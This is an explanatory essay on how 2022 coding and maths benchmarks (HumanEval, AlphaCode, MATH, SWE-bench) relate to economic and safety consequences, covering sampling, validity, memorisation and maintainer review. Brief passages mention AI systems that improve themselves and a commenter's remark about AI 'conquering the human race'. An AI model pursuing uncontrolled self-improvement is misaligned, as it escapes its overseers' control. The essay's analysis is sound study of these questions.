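# Why the Abilities of AI Systems in 2022 Were Hard to Translate into Economic and Safety Consequences

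## What AI systems could do in 2022 and what nobody could infer from it

A language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. For example, it might continue "I like to eat pizza because" with "it is delicious" (Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022, *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*). Predicting text in this way is enough to answer questions and to write prose and programs. A code model is a language model trained further on program code. A programmer types a description of a small task, and the model supplies the code.

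Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. For code, a computer usually runs the model's program on test cases and marks it as passing or failing.

By that measure, progress was fast. In July 2021 OpenAI presented Codex, a code model built from its general language model GPT-3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. On 2 February 2022 Google's sister company DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which wrote whole programs to solve programming-contest puzzles. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reported that it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of the field over ten simulated contests, slightly below the middle. On 21 June GitHub (2022), a site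 where many programmers store and share code, put its coding assistant Copilot on general sale at $10 a month. Copilot ran on a version of Codex and suggested code to a programmer, who stayed in charge of each step. On 30 June *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022) introduced a Google language model for mathematical and scientific questions, an area where earlier models had fallen far short of people. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. When the journal *Science* published the AlphaCode paper on 8 December, an engineer at the Allen Institute for AI was already wondering, in comments to GeekWire, how AlphaCode would compare with ChatGPT as a source of coding suggestions.

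### From a score to a consequence

Getting from a benchmark score to an effect on national income requires assuming that a colleague or customer would accept the programs that pass the tests, that accepted programs save the worker time, that the saved time raises the firm's output, and that the firm's higher output changes employment and the economy's total output. The chain for safety is shorter, since an ability can lead to harm either through someone's use of it or through the system's own actions.

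Codex's headline figure of 28.8% is an average over problems on which its chances of success differed by a factor of 180, so a programmer could not tell from the average how likely Codex was to succeed at a particular task. One of the problems that Chen and colleagues set was to write a function that adds one to each number in a list. A single attempt by Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9. The probability was 0.17 for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

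Even if the add-one function passes the tests, a colleague reviewing it will want to know whether the program already contains such a function, what happens if an entry in the list is missing, and whether adding one was the right idea. The benchmark also supplied the function's name, a one-sentence description and two worked examples, which somebody at work would have to write. Usage figures are slightly better evidence of acceptance than test scores are. Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot is Now Generally Available* quotes GitHub's statement at Copilot's release that the tool was writing nearly 40% of the code in files where programmers had switched it on, in popular languages such as Python. But that figure doesn't measure how long people spent checking the code or how much of it they later threw away.

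Time is next, and here a little arithmetic helps. Let *w* be the minutes a programmer needs to write the function by hand, *d* the minutes needed to describe it to the model, *r* the minutes needed to read the suggestion, and *p* the chance that the suggestion is right. If it is wrong, the programmer writes the function by hand after all. The average time with the tool is then *d* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and the average saving is

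*pw* − (*d* + *r*).

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the add-one function takes two minutes to write by hand, and that describing it and reading the suggestion take one minute together. At *p* = 0.9, the tool saves 0.8 minutes, or 40%. If the odd-numbers function takes three minutes by hand and the same minute to describe and read, the tool loses about half a minute at *p* = 0.17. Both examples come from one benchmark and one model. The formula also favors the tool, because it assumes that the programmer notices every wrong suggestion, when a missed one takes up somebody else's time later. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even a perfectly accurate model would leave the work of precise description and review, and that a large amount of sloppier code could create an illusion of efficiency while moving the effort into reviewing and testing.

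If writing code fills two hours of a programmer's eight-hour day (again an invented figure) and all of it takes 40% less time, the programmer gains 48 minutes, a tenth of the day. Chen and colleagues expected such a limit because engineers also confer with coworkers, write design specifications and upgrade old systems. Even the 48 minutes may not get the firm's product to customers any sooner if it was waiting for review or for a client's decision.

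Inferences about jobs are weaker still. A firm that can make software more cheaply might dismiss programmers, keep them and make more software, or cut its prices and take business from a competitor. Manning and colleagues allowed that Codex might come to replace a larger share of coding work, or that it might raise demand for people who review code, assure its quality or know the customer's business. The outcome depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper, which a test of add-one functions does not measure.

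Fewer steps separate an ability from its safety consequences than from its economic ones, but in 2022 there was less evidence about those steps. An ability to write code matters for crime only if somebody wants to misuse it, does better with the model than with existing tools (researchers call this difference uplift), and gets past the defences. Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. A system could also cause harm without anyone misusing it. Li and colleagues addressed that possibility in two sentences at the end of their discussion of AlphaCode's impact, saying that coding ability could lead to systems that write and improve themselves, and so quickly to more advanced ones. They did not estimate how likely this was or how far off.

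In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the system astounding but did not think it was obvious how solving contest problems would lead to "conquering the human race or whatever". One of his readers, Søren Elverlin, replied that the standard answer is self-improvement, and that anyone hiring a person to improve AlphaCode would consider the skills it had shown "relevant, though not central". That seems a fair assessment, since contest programming is part of what AI research requires, but in 2022 nobody had measured how large a part.

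### OpenAI's research agenda of March 2022

The developers of these systems knew the economic question was open. In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that precise prediction was difficult "without user or market signal". Eight months later, in March 2022, OpenAI published the agenda by Manning and colleagues and invited outside researchers to work on it.

They gave safety as their first reason. They counted sudden falls in the demand for labour, more frequent job changes and wider inequality as safety risks, because people who lose their jobs often earn less for years afterwards and historians have linked sharp drops in labour demand to unrest. They wrote that Codex did not yet threaten disruption on that scale, but that later models could, and that researchers would need working methods by then. Codex would serve as a test case for studying its successors. Somebody would also have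 to decide whether and how to release a model, how to design it and what governments should do about its effects, and they wanted evidence for those decisions. Another reason was OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would benefit everyone.

Manning and colleagues proposed to study six outcomes. They classed productivity, employment and skills as direct effects, and the other three as indirect.

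| Outcome | Example of a question | Example of the evidence they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | How does Codex change what workers, teams and firms produce? | Random assignment of the tool to workers, teams or firms |
| Employment | Which coding tasks does it take over, and what do those workers do instead? | Job advertisements; the make-up of teams over time |
| Skills | Do students who learn with Codex learn different things? | Observation of coding courses |
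| Competition between firms | When might adoption raise the risk of harmful monopolies? | Traits of the firms that grow faster after adopting |
| Consumer prices | Do lower costs reach the customer? | A method of measurement, still to be developed |
| Inequality | Which firms and people adopt the tool, and who gains? | Wages at firms with and without it |

Researchers have to know whether a tool makes production cheaper before they can work out its effect on prices, so the order of the studies mattered. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that isolating a causal effect on competition would take several hundred firms, and they put that work off. They also noted that OpenAI decided who could use Codex and for what. Because this put the company in an awkward position to study its own product's effects, they gave priority to projects best led by outsiders.

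In its public call for collaborators, OpenAI (2022) wrote that recent evidence suggested little immediate risk of widespread unemployment from AI. The study it cited may well have been right, but it dated from 2020, before Codex, so OpenAI's reassurance was based on what earlier kinds of AI had done.

### First reactions to AlphaCode

Outside the laboratories, people drew conclusions faster. James Shore, a working programmer, began *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming* with a problem that AlphaCode had solved. Given two strings of letters, the task is to determine whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. AlphaCode's program compares the strings from the end. It moves on to the next pair when the last letters match and drops two letters from the first string when they differ, because pressing Backspace instead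 of typing a letter also deletes the letter before it. The solution is neat and not obvious from the problem statement.

Shore was impressed but not worried. He thought programming was mainly working out what people want and expressing it clearly, in a form that others can change later, and that algorithms and mathematics were a very small part of the job. He granted that a successor to AlphaCode might do real programming work, but thought somebody would still have to define the problem for it, much as programmers today write source code that a compiler turns into something a machine can run.

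In *Learning to code will not save your kids*, published in *Fortune* six days after DeepMind's announcement, Kahn (2022) came to nearly the opposite view. He thought systems like AlphaCode probably marked the point when the world would start to need fewer of its "vast armies of human coders". He argued that once a company has trained such a system, each further program costs little compared with a team's wages, that later versions will be better and cheaper, and that machines will eventually take over the checking that people still do. He expected this to take longer than some technologists had warned.

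Kahn based part of his case on the misreading that AlphaCode completed new tasks as well as an average human coder. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Davis (2022) objected to a headline that made the same comparison, because DeepMind had claimed no such thing. AlphaCode had matched the middling contestant in programming contests, and Li and colleagues described contestants as a self-selected group. Kahn also wrote that AlphaCode generated several hundred candidate programs per problem. Davis put the number at 50,000 to a million, and AlphaCode discarded nearly all of them by running them on the sample inputs and outputs that contest organisers provide. Davis estimated that without those samples, its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. Customers rarely provide such samples, and Peter Schrammel, a computer scientist and co-founder of a software company, told Tech Monitor that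 the main challenge in real development is getting the requirements out of people's heads.

But Kahn's factual errors do not make Shore right. Shore estimated from experience, not measurement, that algorithms are a small part of the work. And even if someone must always define the problem, a firm might need fewer people, with one person who writes specifications replacing ten who write code. Schrammel had a better argument for calm, which was that compilers had automated much tedious work without reducing the number of developers. But compilers are only one precedent, and they left the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

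Matt Welsh's *The End of Programming*, published in Communications of the ACM in early 2023, went further than Kahn. Welsh expected AI to eventually write all programs, with people supervising at best. This is close to Shore's picture of people who specify while machines produce the code. Welsh and Shore disagreed about whether the remaining work would still be programming, and neither had evidence about how many people would do it.

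### Why the date of the tool matters

Much more evidence exists now. Some researchers have studied the systems of 2022, often publishing their results years later, while others have studied the much stronger systems that followed. The distinction depends on which tool people were using, which can't be inferred from the publication year.

A study of Copilot as it was in 2022 can link a model's known scores to its effect on work. If programmers finished their work sooner with it, then a model with roughly those scores saved time under those conditions. A study of a 2026 system cannot show this, because the way of working has changed along with the ability. A coding agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and testing its own work, so one description and one review may cover hours of work instead of a single function, which changes the arithmetic of the add-one example. By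 March 2026, *What do coders do after AI?* (Dash, 2026) was describing models as close to becoming entire software factories. If such models put programmers out of work, that bears on Kahn's forecast about AlphaCode's successors, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the outcome from AlphaCode's contest rank.

The same caution applies to the sceptics. Davis suggested that AlphaCode's method might need 10<sup>60</sup> samples to produce a 200-line program, but noted that only an experiment could settle the question. This was a reasonable warning about that method, and the success of later systems that work differently does not refute it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a research scientist at the software company ServiceNow, told Tech Monitor in the same month that AI coding at the level of a skilled human was "still light-years away". His forecast was about the whole field, and the coding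 agents of 2026 have made it obsolete.

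## What the coding and language tests of 2022 measured

Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For each problem, the model completes a Python function from its name and description, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests, which average 7.7 per problem. Older benchmarks compared the model's text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues dropped that method because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. In their data, incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

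They also wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, which included solutions to many published exercises. Codex could have scored well on a test made of those exercises by reproducing solutions from its training data.

HumanEval's problems are short. Li and colleagues put the median solution at about 150 characters, a quarter as long as a typical contest solution. Codex does much worse as problems get longer. Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple instructions, such as putting a text into lower case and then removing every third character, and each added instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. They noted that a human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain any number. A HumanEval score is therefore a poor guide to how Codex would do on a longer function, even one made entirely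 of easy parts.

### One attempt or a hundred

A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it can write a different program each time it is given the same problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* programs sampled from the model passes all the tests for a problem.

Suppose the model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass. Now draw *k* of the *n* programs at random. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*, there are C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. The chance of drawing only failures is the ratio of these two numbers, so

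pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem.

If 5 of 100 programs for a problem are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 5%. For ten programs, the ratio is (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 0.58, so pass@10 is about 42%. Chen and colleagues rejected as biased a simpler method, which treats 5% as the true chance of success and calculates 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. Its results are too low on average, because overestimating the chance of success raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

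With 100 samples per problem, Codex's score rose from 28.8% to 70.2% (the paper's results table has 72.3%). If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The roughly 30% left unsolved must be problems on which its chance was close to zero. The 70.2% also includes problems that Codex rarely solved. The letter-unscrambling function, which Codex got right once in 200 attempts, has about a 39% chance of counting as solved in 100 attempts.

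Someone still has to find the one good program among the hundred. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the score of a model whose best sample is picked by an "oracle" that already knows the tests. They also measured performance without the oracle, using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among a hundred. When the researchers instead submitted the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so about five sixths of the gain from extra sampling was lost.

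So the 70.2% has economic value only where programs can be checked quickly. A programmer who had to read candidates for the unscrambling function at a minute each would need more than three hours, on average, to reach a correct one. If tests already exist, a computer can check the candidates instead. Some programming work comes with tests, and Chen and colleagues pointed out that teams usually require them before adding new code. But the tests have to be good enough to catch wrong programs, and HumanEval's often weren't. Li and colleagues took 50 HumanEval problems whose tests a small model of theirs had passed within 200 samples, read one passing program for each, and estimated that 30% of these programs were wrong. That rate applies to heavy sampling by a weak model. Codex's single-sample score is probably less inflated, because trying more programs gives a wrong one more chances to pass.

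Later versions of Codex improved on both figures. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists one of them, code-davinci-002, at 47.0% with one sample and 92.1% with a hundred, a gap about as wide as before.

### How AlphaCode got its rank

Programming contests provide a cheap check in the example inputs and outputs that come with each problem, and DeepMind built AlphaCode around it.

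AlphaCode first learned to predict code from 715 gigabytes of GitHub files in twelve programming languages. It then trained on 13,328 contest problems along with solutions people had submitted, each solution labeled correct or incorrect. When AlphaCode attempted a new problem, the researchers put the label for a correct solution at the top so that the model would imitate successful contestants.

For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The researchers added randomly chosen hints about the problem's type and difficulty, which made the attempts more varied. Running the programs on the problem's examples eliminated about 99% of them, and on roughly one problem in ten it eliminated all of them.

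On other problems thousands of programs survived, and contests penalise wrong submissions. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to generate further inputs. Nobody knew the correct outputs for these inputs, but the method didn't need them. AlphaCode grouped programs that gave the same outputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. The idea is that programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones all behave alike and so tend to form large groups.

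AlphaCode solved more problems when it generated more samples, but it needed many more samples to improve. On the problems that DeepMind used to develop the system, it solved 21.0% with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million.

AlphaCode's headline rank of "top 54.3%" is its average over ten contests that the site Codeforces held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, with a range from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. Contests also penalise slowness, and since the researchers simulated AlphaCode's participation, they had to estimate how long it would have taken. The average would have been 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and 77.2% with the largest. AlphaCode's estimated Codeforces rating was still higher than those of 72% of the people who had entered a contest in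 the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggested that stronger competitors enter more often, which would make the field in any one contest stronger than the full group of recent entrants.

None of these figures covers work with vague requirements. Li and colleagues reworded some problems and tested a smaller version of AlphaCode on them. On one selected set, 17.1% of samples were correct with the original description and 0.03% with a version that left details out. The comparison is a little unfair, since no contestant could reliably solve a problem with missing details either. But a programmer at work would ask somebody for those details, which AlphaCode had no way to do.

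A Codeforces rank doesn't reflect how well a program fits into existing code, how easy it is to maintain or how well colleagues can understand it. In AlphaCode's solution to the Backspace problem, the variable *t* first holds the number of test cases and a few lines later holds one of the strings. The program runs correctly and gets full marks on Codeforces, but a colleague reviewing it would probably ask for a different variable name.

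### Exam questions: MMLU, MATH and Minerva

Outside programming, two benchmarks of academic questions attracted much of the attention in 2022. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from the humanities to the hard sciences. Students collected the questions from free sources online. Workers without special training, hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, got 34.5% right. The paper estimated that experts would get 89.8% right, based on 95th-percentile scores for the exams that published them and educated guesses for the rest.

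MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests. One of them asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there are six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair. Only the final answer is graded. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) that language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Bigger models did only slightly better than small ones. Extrapolating this trend, the researchers calculated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to reach 40%. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms. The practical consequence they foresaw was that people could use a model scoring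 40% to cheat on homework.

In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, on scientific papers and on web pages that contained mathematics, keeping the formulas intact. They gave the model four worked solutions before each question, and it wrote out its reasoning before answering. With a single answer per question, PaLM scored 8.8% and Minerva 33.6%. Minerva reached 50.3% when it answered each question 64 times and the most common final answer counted. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, choosing the most common answer raised Minerva's score from 63.9% to 75.0%.

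Voting needs no answer key, so a user could do it too. The 50.3% therefore reflects what a user could achieve better than a pass@64 score would have. The results for a smaller Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, clearly show the same distinction that mattered for Codex.

| System and test | One attempt | Many attempts, chosen without the tests or answers | Many attempts, chosen with them |
|---|---|---|---|
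| Codex-S on HumanEval (100 attempts) | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| Minerva 62B on MATH (256 attempts) | 27.6% | 43.4% | 84.5% |

Some of the 84.5% also reflects wrong reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected answers that were right only once in 256 attempts and estimated that about 30% were of this kind. Among ordinary single answers, the rate was 8% overall and 30% on the hardest problems. Such errors hardly matter in a homework exercise, but they would matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to reuse the derivation.

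The 50.3% is more impressive the harder MATH is, and people disagreed about how hard it is. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Language models surprised us* argued that the problems were difficult for people and that most college-educated adults would get well under half of them right. Progress had also been much faster than the forecasters commissioned by Steinhardt (*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, 2022) had predicted. But a reader of the blog post downloaded the dataset and concluded that many of the questions, perhaps most, only require putting numbers into a known formula. The reader suspected that people had scored so low because of the time limit.

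Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. They scored 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 out of 20. One of the students who scored 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and missed two problems through arithmetic slips. Nobody tested ordinary adults, so the claim about them is a plausible guess. Minerva's score of 50.3% was higher than that of one of the six students, and its single-answer score of 33.6% was lower than all six.

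The early scores of 3.0% to 6.9% had probably made MATH look harder for machines than it was. A commenter on *ai forecasting one year in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that researchers had tried few models and few ways of questioning them. Lewkowycz and colleagues' results support this point, since an OpenAI model that was already publicly available scored 19.1% under their conditions, nearly three times the published record. So part of Minerva's improvement on that record came from ability that existing models already had but nobody had drawn out.

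Both sides of the dispute can be right about the problems, because MATH runs from the opening questions of a middle-school contest to problems that challenge the best students in the country. Minerva's average of 50.3% doesn't show whether it solved the routine half or about half of the problems at every level. Minerva clearly learned a lot of mathematics, but in the Minerva paper Lewkowycz and colleagues judged that its potential impact on society was limited, because it remained well below human performance and nobody could check its answers automatically.

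### Construct validity

Hendrycks and colleagues presented MATH as a test of problem-solving rather than routine calculation. If most of the questions are routine, the test measures something else. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. They developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

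Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied the concept of validity to language models. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. Validity can fail at each link between these. The task may leave out important parts of the phenomenon, or demand something unrelated, such as an unusual answer format. The questions may also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. Minerva's accuracy, for instance, fell from more than 80% on 10-digit additions to somewhat more than 20% on 18-digit ones.

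A test's validity also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Chen and colleagues claimed that HumanEval measures whether a model can write a working function from a description, and it does this fairly well for short functions, apart from the weak tests. People who read the 28.8% score as a measure of general programming ability were relying on a claim that Chen and colleagues had not made.

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to see how common such problems are. A keyword filter reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. 29 experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 53.4% of these papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Nearly half of the papers that defined the phenomenon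 being measured used a definition that is open to dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. If HumanEval's 164 problems were a random sample of short Python problems, the margin of error on a score of 28.8% could be up to seven percentage points in either direction. That doesn't matter for a comparison with GPT-3's score of zero, but it would for a comparison between two models a few points apart.

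The review has limits. Two experts independently read a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately. The review left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and most of its papers date from after 2022, so its percentages describe the field's general practice better than any test in this section. About half of the papers give no argument that their test is valid, but the test may still be good.

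### Memorised problems

A test also loses validity if the model has seen the answers. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar and D'Ambros, December 2022) reported an experiment with 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a website of programming exercises. Codex solved 111 of them, or 96%, on the first attempt. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* lists the same version, code-davinci-001, at 39% on HumanEval. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty, but the gap was reason to ask whether Codex was working out the HackerRank problems or recalling answers it had seen.

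The researchers then deleted the parts of 100 HackerRank problems that specify exactly how a program must read its input and format its output. Many other formats would have been just as sensible, but Codex still produced the required one in 84 cases. Some of these may have been lucky guesses at common conventions, but the next result is harder to explain as guessing. The researchers took 88 problems whose first sentence doesn't state the task and gave Codex only that sentence. In 33 cases, it wrote the full solution. One such sentence mentions only that a Dr. John Wesley keeps a spreadsheet of students and their marks. Codex responded with a program that calculates the average mark, as the original exercise requires.

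Finally, the researchers changed the tasks. For example, when they changed an exercise to ask for the product of the numbers in a set instead of the sum, Codex still calculated the sum. It solved 3 of 20 such variants, though a person who could do the original exercises would find most of the variants no harder.

HumanEval was safer because its problems were new, but new problems only partly protect against memorized answers. One HumanEval problem asks for XOR, a standard logical operation, which Codex could program. When Karmakar and D'Ambros replaced XOR with less common logical operations such as NAND, Codex failed.

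Other systems did better on similar checks. Li and colleagues made sure that AlphaCode's training data was older than every problem they tested it on, and they found no sign that it copied the core logic of earlier solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched Minerva's training data for problems it had solved most confidently and found none of them. They also reworded 20 problems or changed their numbers, and accuracy did not clearly fall. This is nearly the same test that Codex failed on HackerRank. The developers ran these checks on their own systems, and the Minerva checks used the 62-billion-parameter version rather than the one that scored 50.3%. Still, the results suggest that memorisation affected particular models on particular tests and doesn't account for the progress of 2022 as a whole.

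Memorization also undermines some inferences more than others. A programmer who needs a function that thousands of people have already written can rely on a model that remembers it, and much everyday code is of this kind. But the 96% would be a serious overestimate for anything new, or for a familiar task with one unusual requirement. An employer who doesn't know how much of a job is of each kind can't tell which figure to use.

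Bean and colleagues add that developers can contaminate a benchmark without any model seeing the answers. When a whole field works on raising one score, it keeps the methods that happen to suit that test.

### Did flawed tests still rank systems correctly?

A defender of these benchmarks can argue that they still rank systems correctly despite these problems, just as a ruler with the wrong markings still shows which of two planks is longer. HumanEval's rankings look sensible. Scores rose steadily with size across eight versions of Codex, from 2.0% for the smallest to 28.8% for the largest, and the large Codex beat general models trained on little code.

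Evidence from much later models supports the reply. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and none was negative. A single underlying factor accounted for about three quarters of the variation that the tests had in common. An earlier study that Zhu cites found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. The results would not agree so well if each test mostly measured its own quirks.

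But agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the common factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any test of ability would rank them above older ones. The tests may also share flaws, and Zhu did not compare the scores with anything outside testing, such as the models' effects on a business. Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to represent paid work, but they did not form a separate group. This could mean general ability carries over to work, or that the work benchmarks resemble exams more than their makers hoped.

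Even on one test, the ranking of two models can depend on how many samples each is allowed. In the survey's list, code-davinci-001 scores 39% with one sample and a version of the later model Code Llama scores 36.0%, but with a hundred samples that version of Code Llama leads by 89.8% to 84.1%. A buyer with good automatic tests should therefore prefer Code Llama, and one with no easy way to check programs should prefer code-davinci-001.

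The reply therefore holds for large differences. Codex was better at programming than GPT-3, and Minerva was better at mathematics than PaLM, so someone choosing between the models in either pair in 2022 could have relied on the scores. Someone trying to predict the effect on programmers' work needed to know how much better, in units such as minutes, and on which tasks. By the arithmetic of the previous section, raising the chance of a correct program by ten percentage points saves 12 seconds on a function that takes two minutes to write by hand and three minutes on one that takes half an hour, although the models would rank the same in both cases.

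## Tests built to resemble paid work

HumanEval's problems stand alone and take a few lines to solve, while most paid programming means changing an existing program. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, draws its problems from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report faults or request features in messages called issues. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which others review and either merge or reject. Each SWE-bench problem starts from an issue that a pull request has resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Its changes must then pass two sets of tests that it cannot see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is resolved. The other already passes on the old code, so it catches changes that break something else.

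To solve such a problem, a model has to find the right place in a large program, working from a description written for human colleagues. That is much closer to a programmer's daily work than adding one to each number in a list. But the tests came from the original pull requests, where programmers had written them to check one particular fix. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 that they had approved as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on it when they released a model.

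In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the problems models still failed had bad tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one problem, from a tool called pylint, the tests require a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a model that fixes the fault with a function of any other name fails. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model relying on skill alone could hardly score above 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

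Models had also seen answers in training, since the twelve projects are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's later history. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could recite the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Such insistent questioning doesn't show how often memory helps in a normal run. But 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the record had risen in the previous six months.

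OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones, so not all of the broken tasks are impossible. Some have tests so limited that an incomplete fix passes. The faults therefore raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others, and correcting a model's score requires checking its answers one by one.

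### Changes that pass the tests and still get rejected

Even perfect tests check only what the code does. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter a project, also cares whether other people can read the code and build on it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, California, has studied how much this matters.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff then reviewed the code and found that the projects often could not merge it as it stood, because working code lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke their formatting rules.

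In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) had four actual maintainers, from three of the SWE-bench projects, review 296 changes by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also included 47 of the original human changes. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. After that correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automatic test score on average. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

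Some rejections were about style. In others, the maintainer found that the change did not fix the issue or broke other code, even though it had passed every test.

The formula from the first section shows roughly how this affects the time saved. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to do a task, or 12 minutes to describe it to the tool and read the result. If 60% of the changes are usable, the tool saves 6 minutes per task on average. If only 30% are usable, it loses 3 minutes. This assumes that the programmer redoes every rejected change from scratch, which overstates the loss when the problem is formatting. But METR found a similar gap when it counted every change that a maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to a merge.

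METR thought that better instructions would fix many of the faults, and it did not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human contributors normally revise their work. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The gap widened by 9.6 points a year across the five models, but when METR kept only models that had held the record, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

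### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' judgement into the scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those that a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. If the agent has written its own tests, the grader runs them on the old code, where they should fail.

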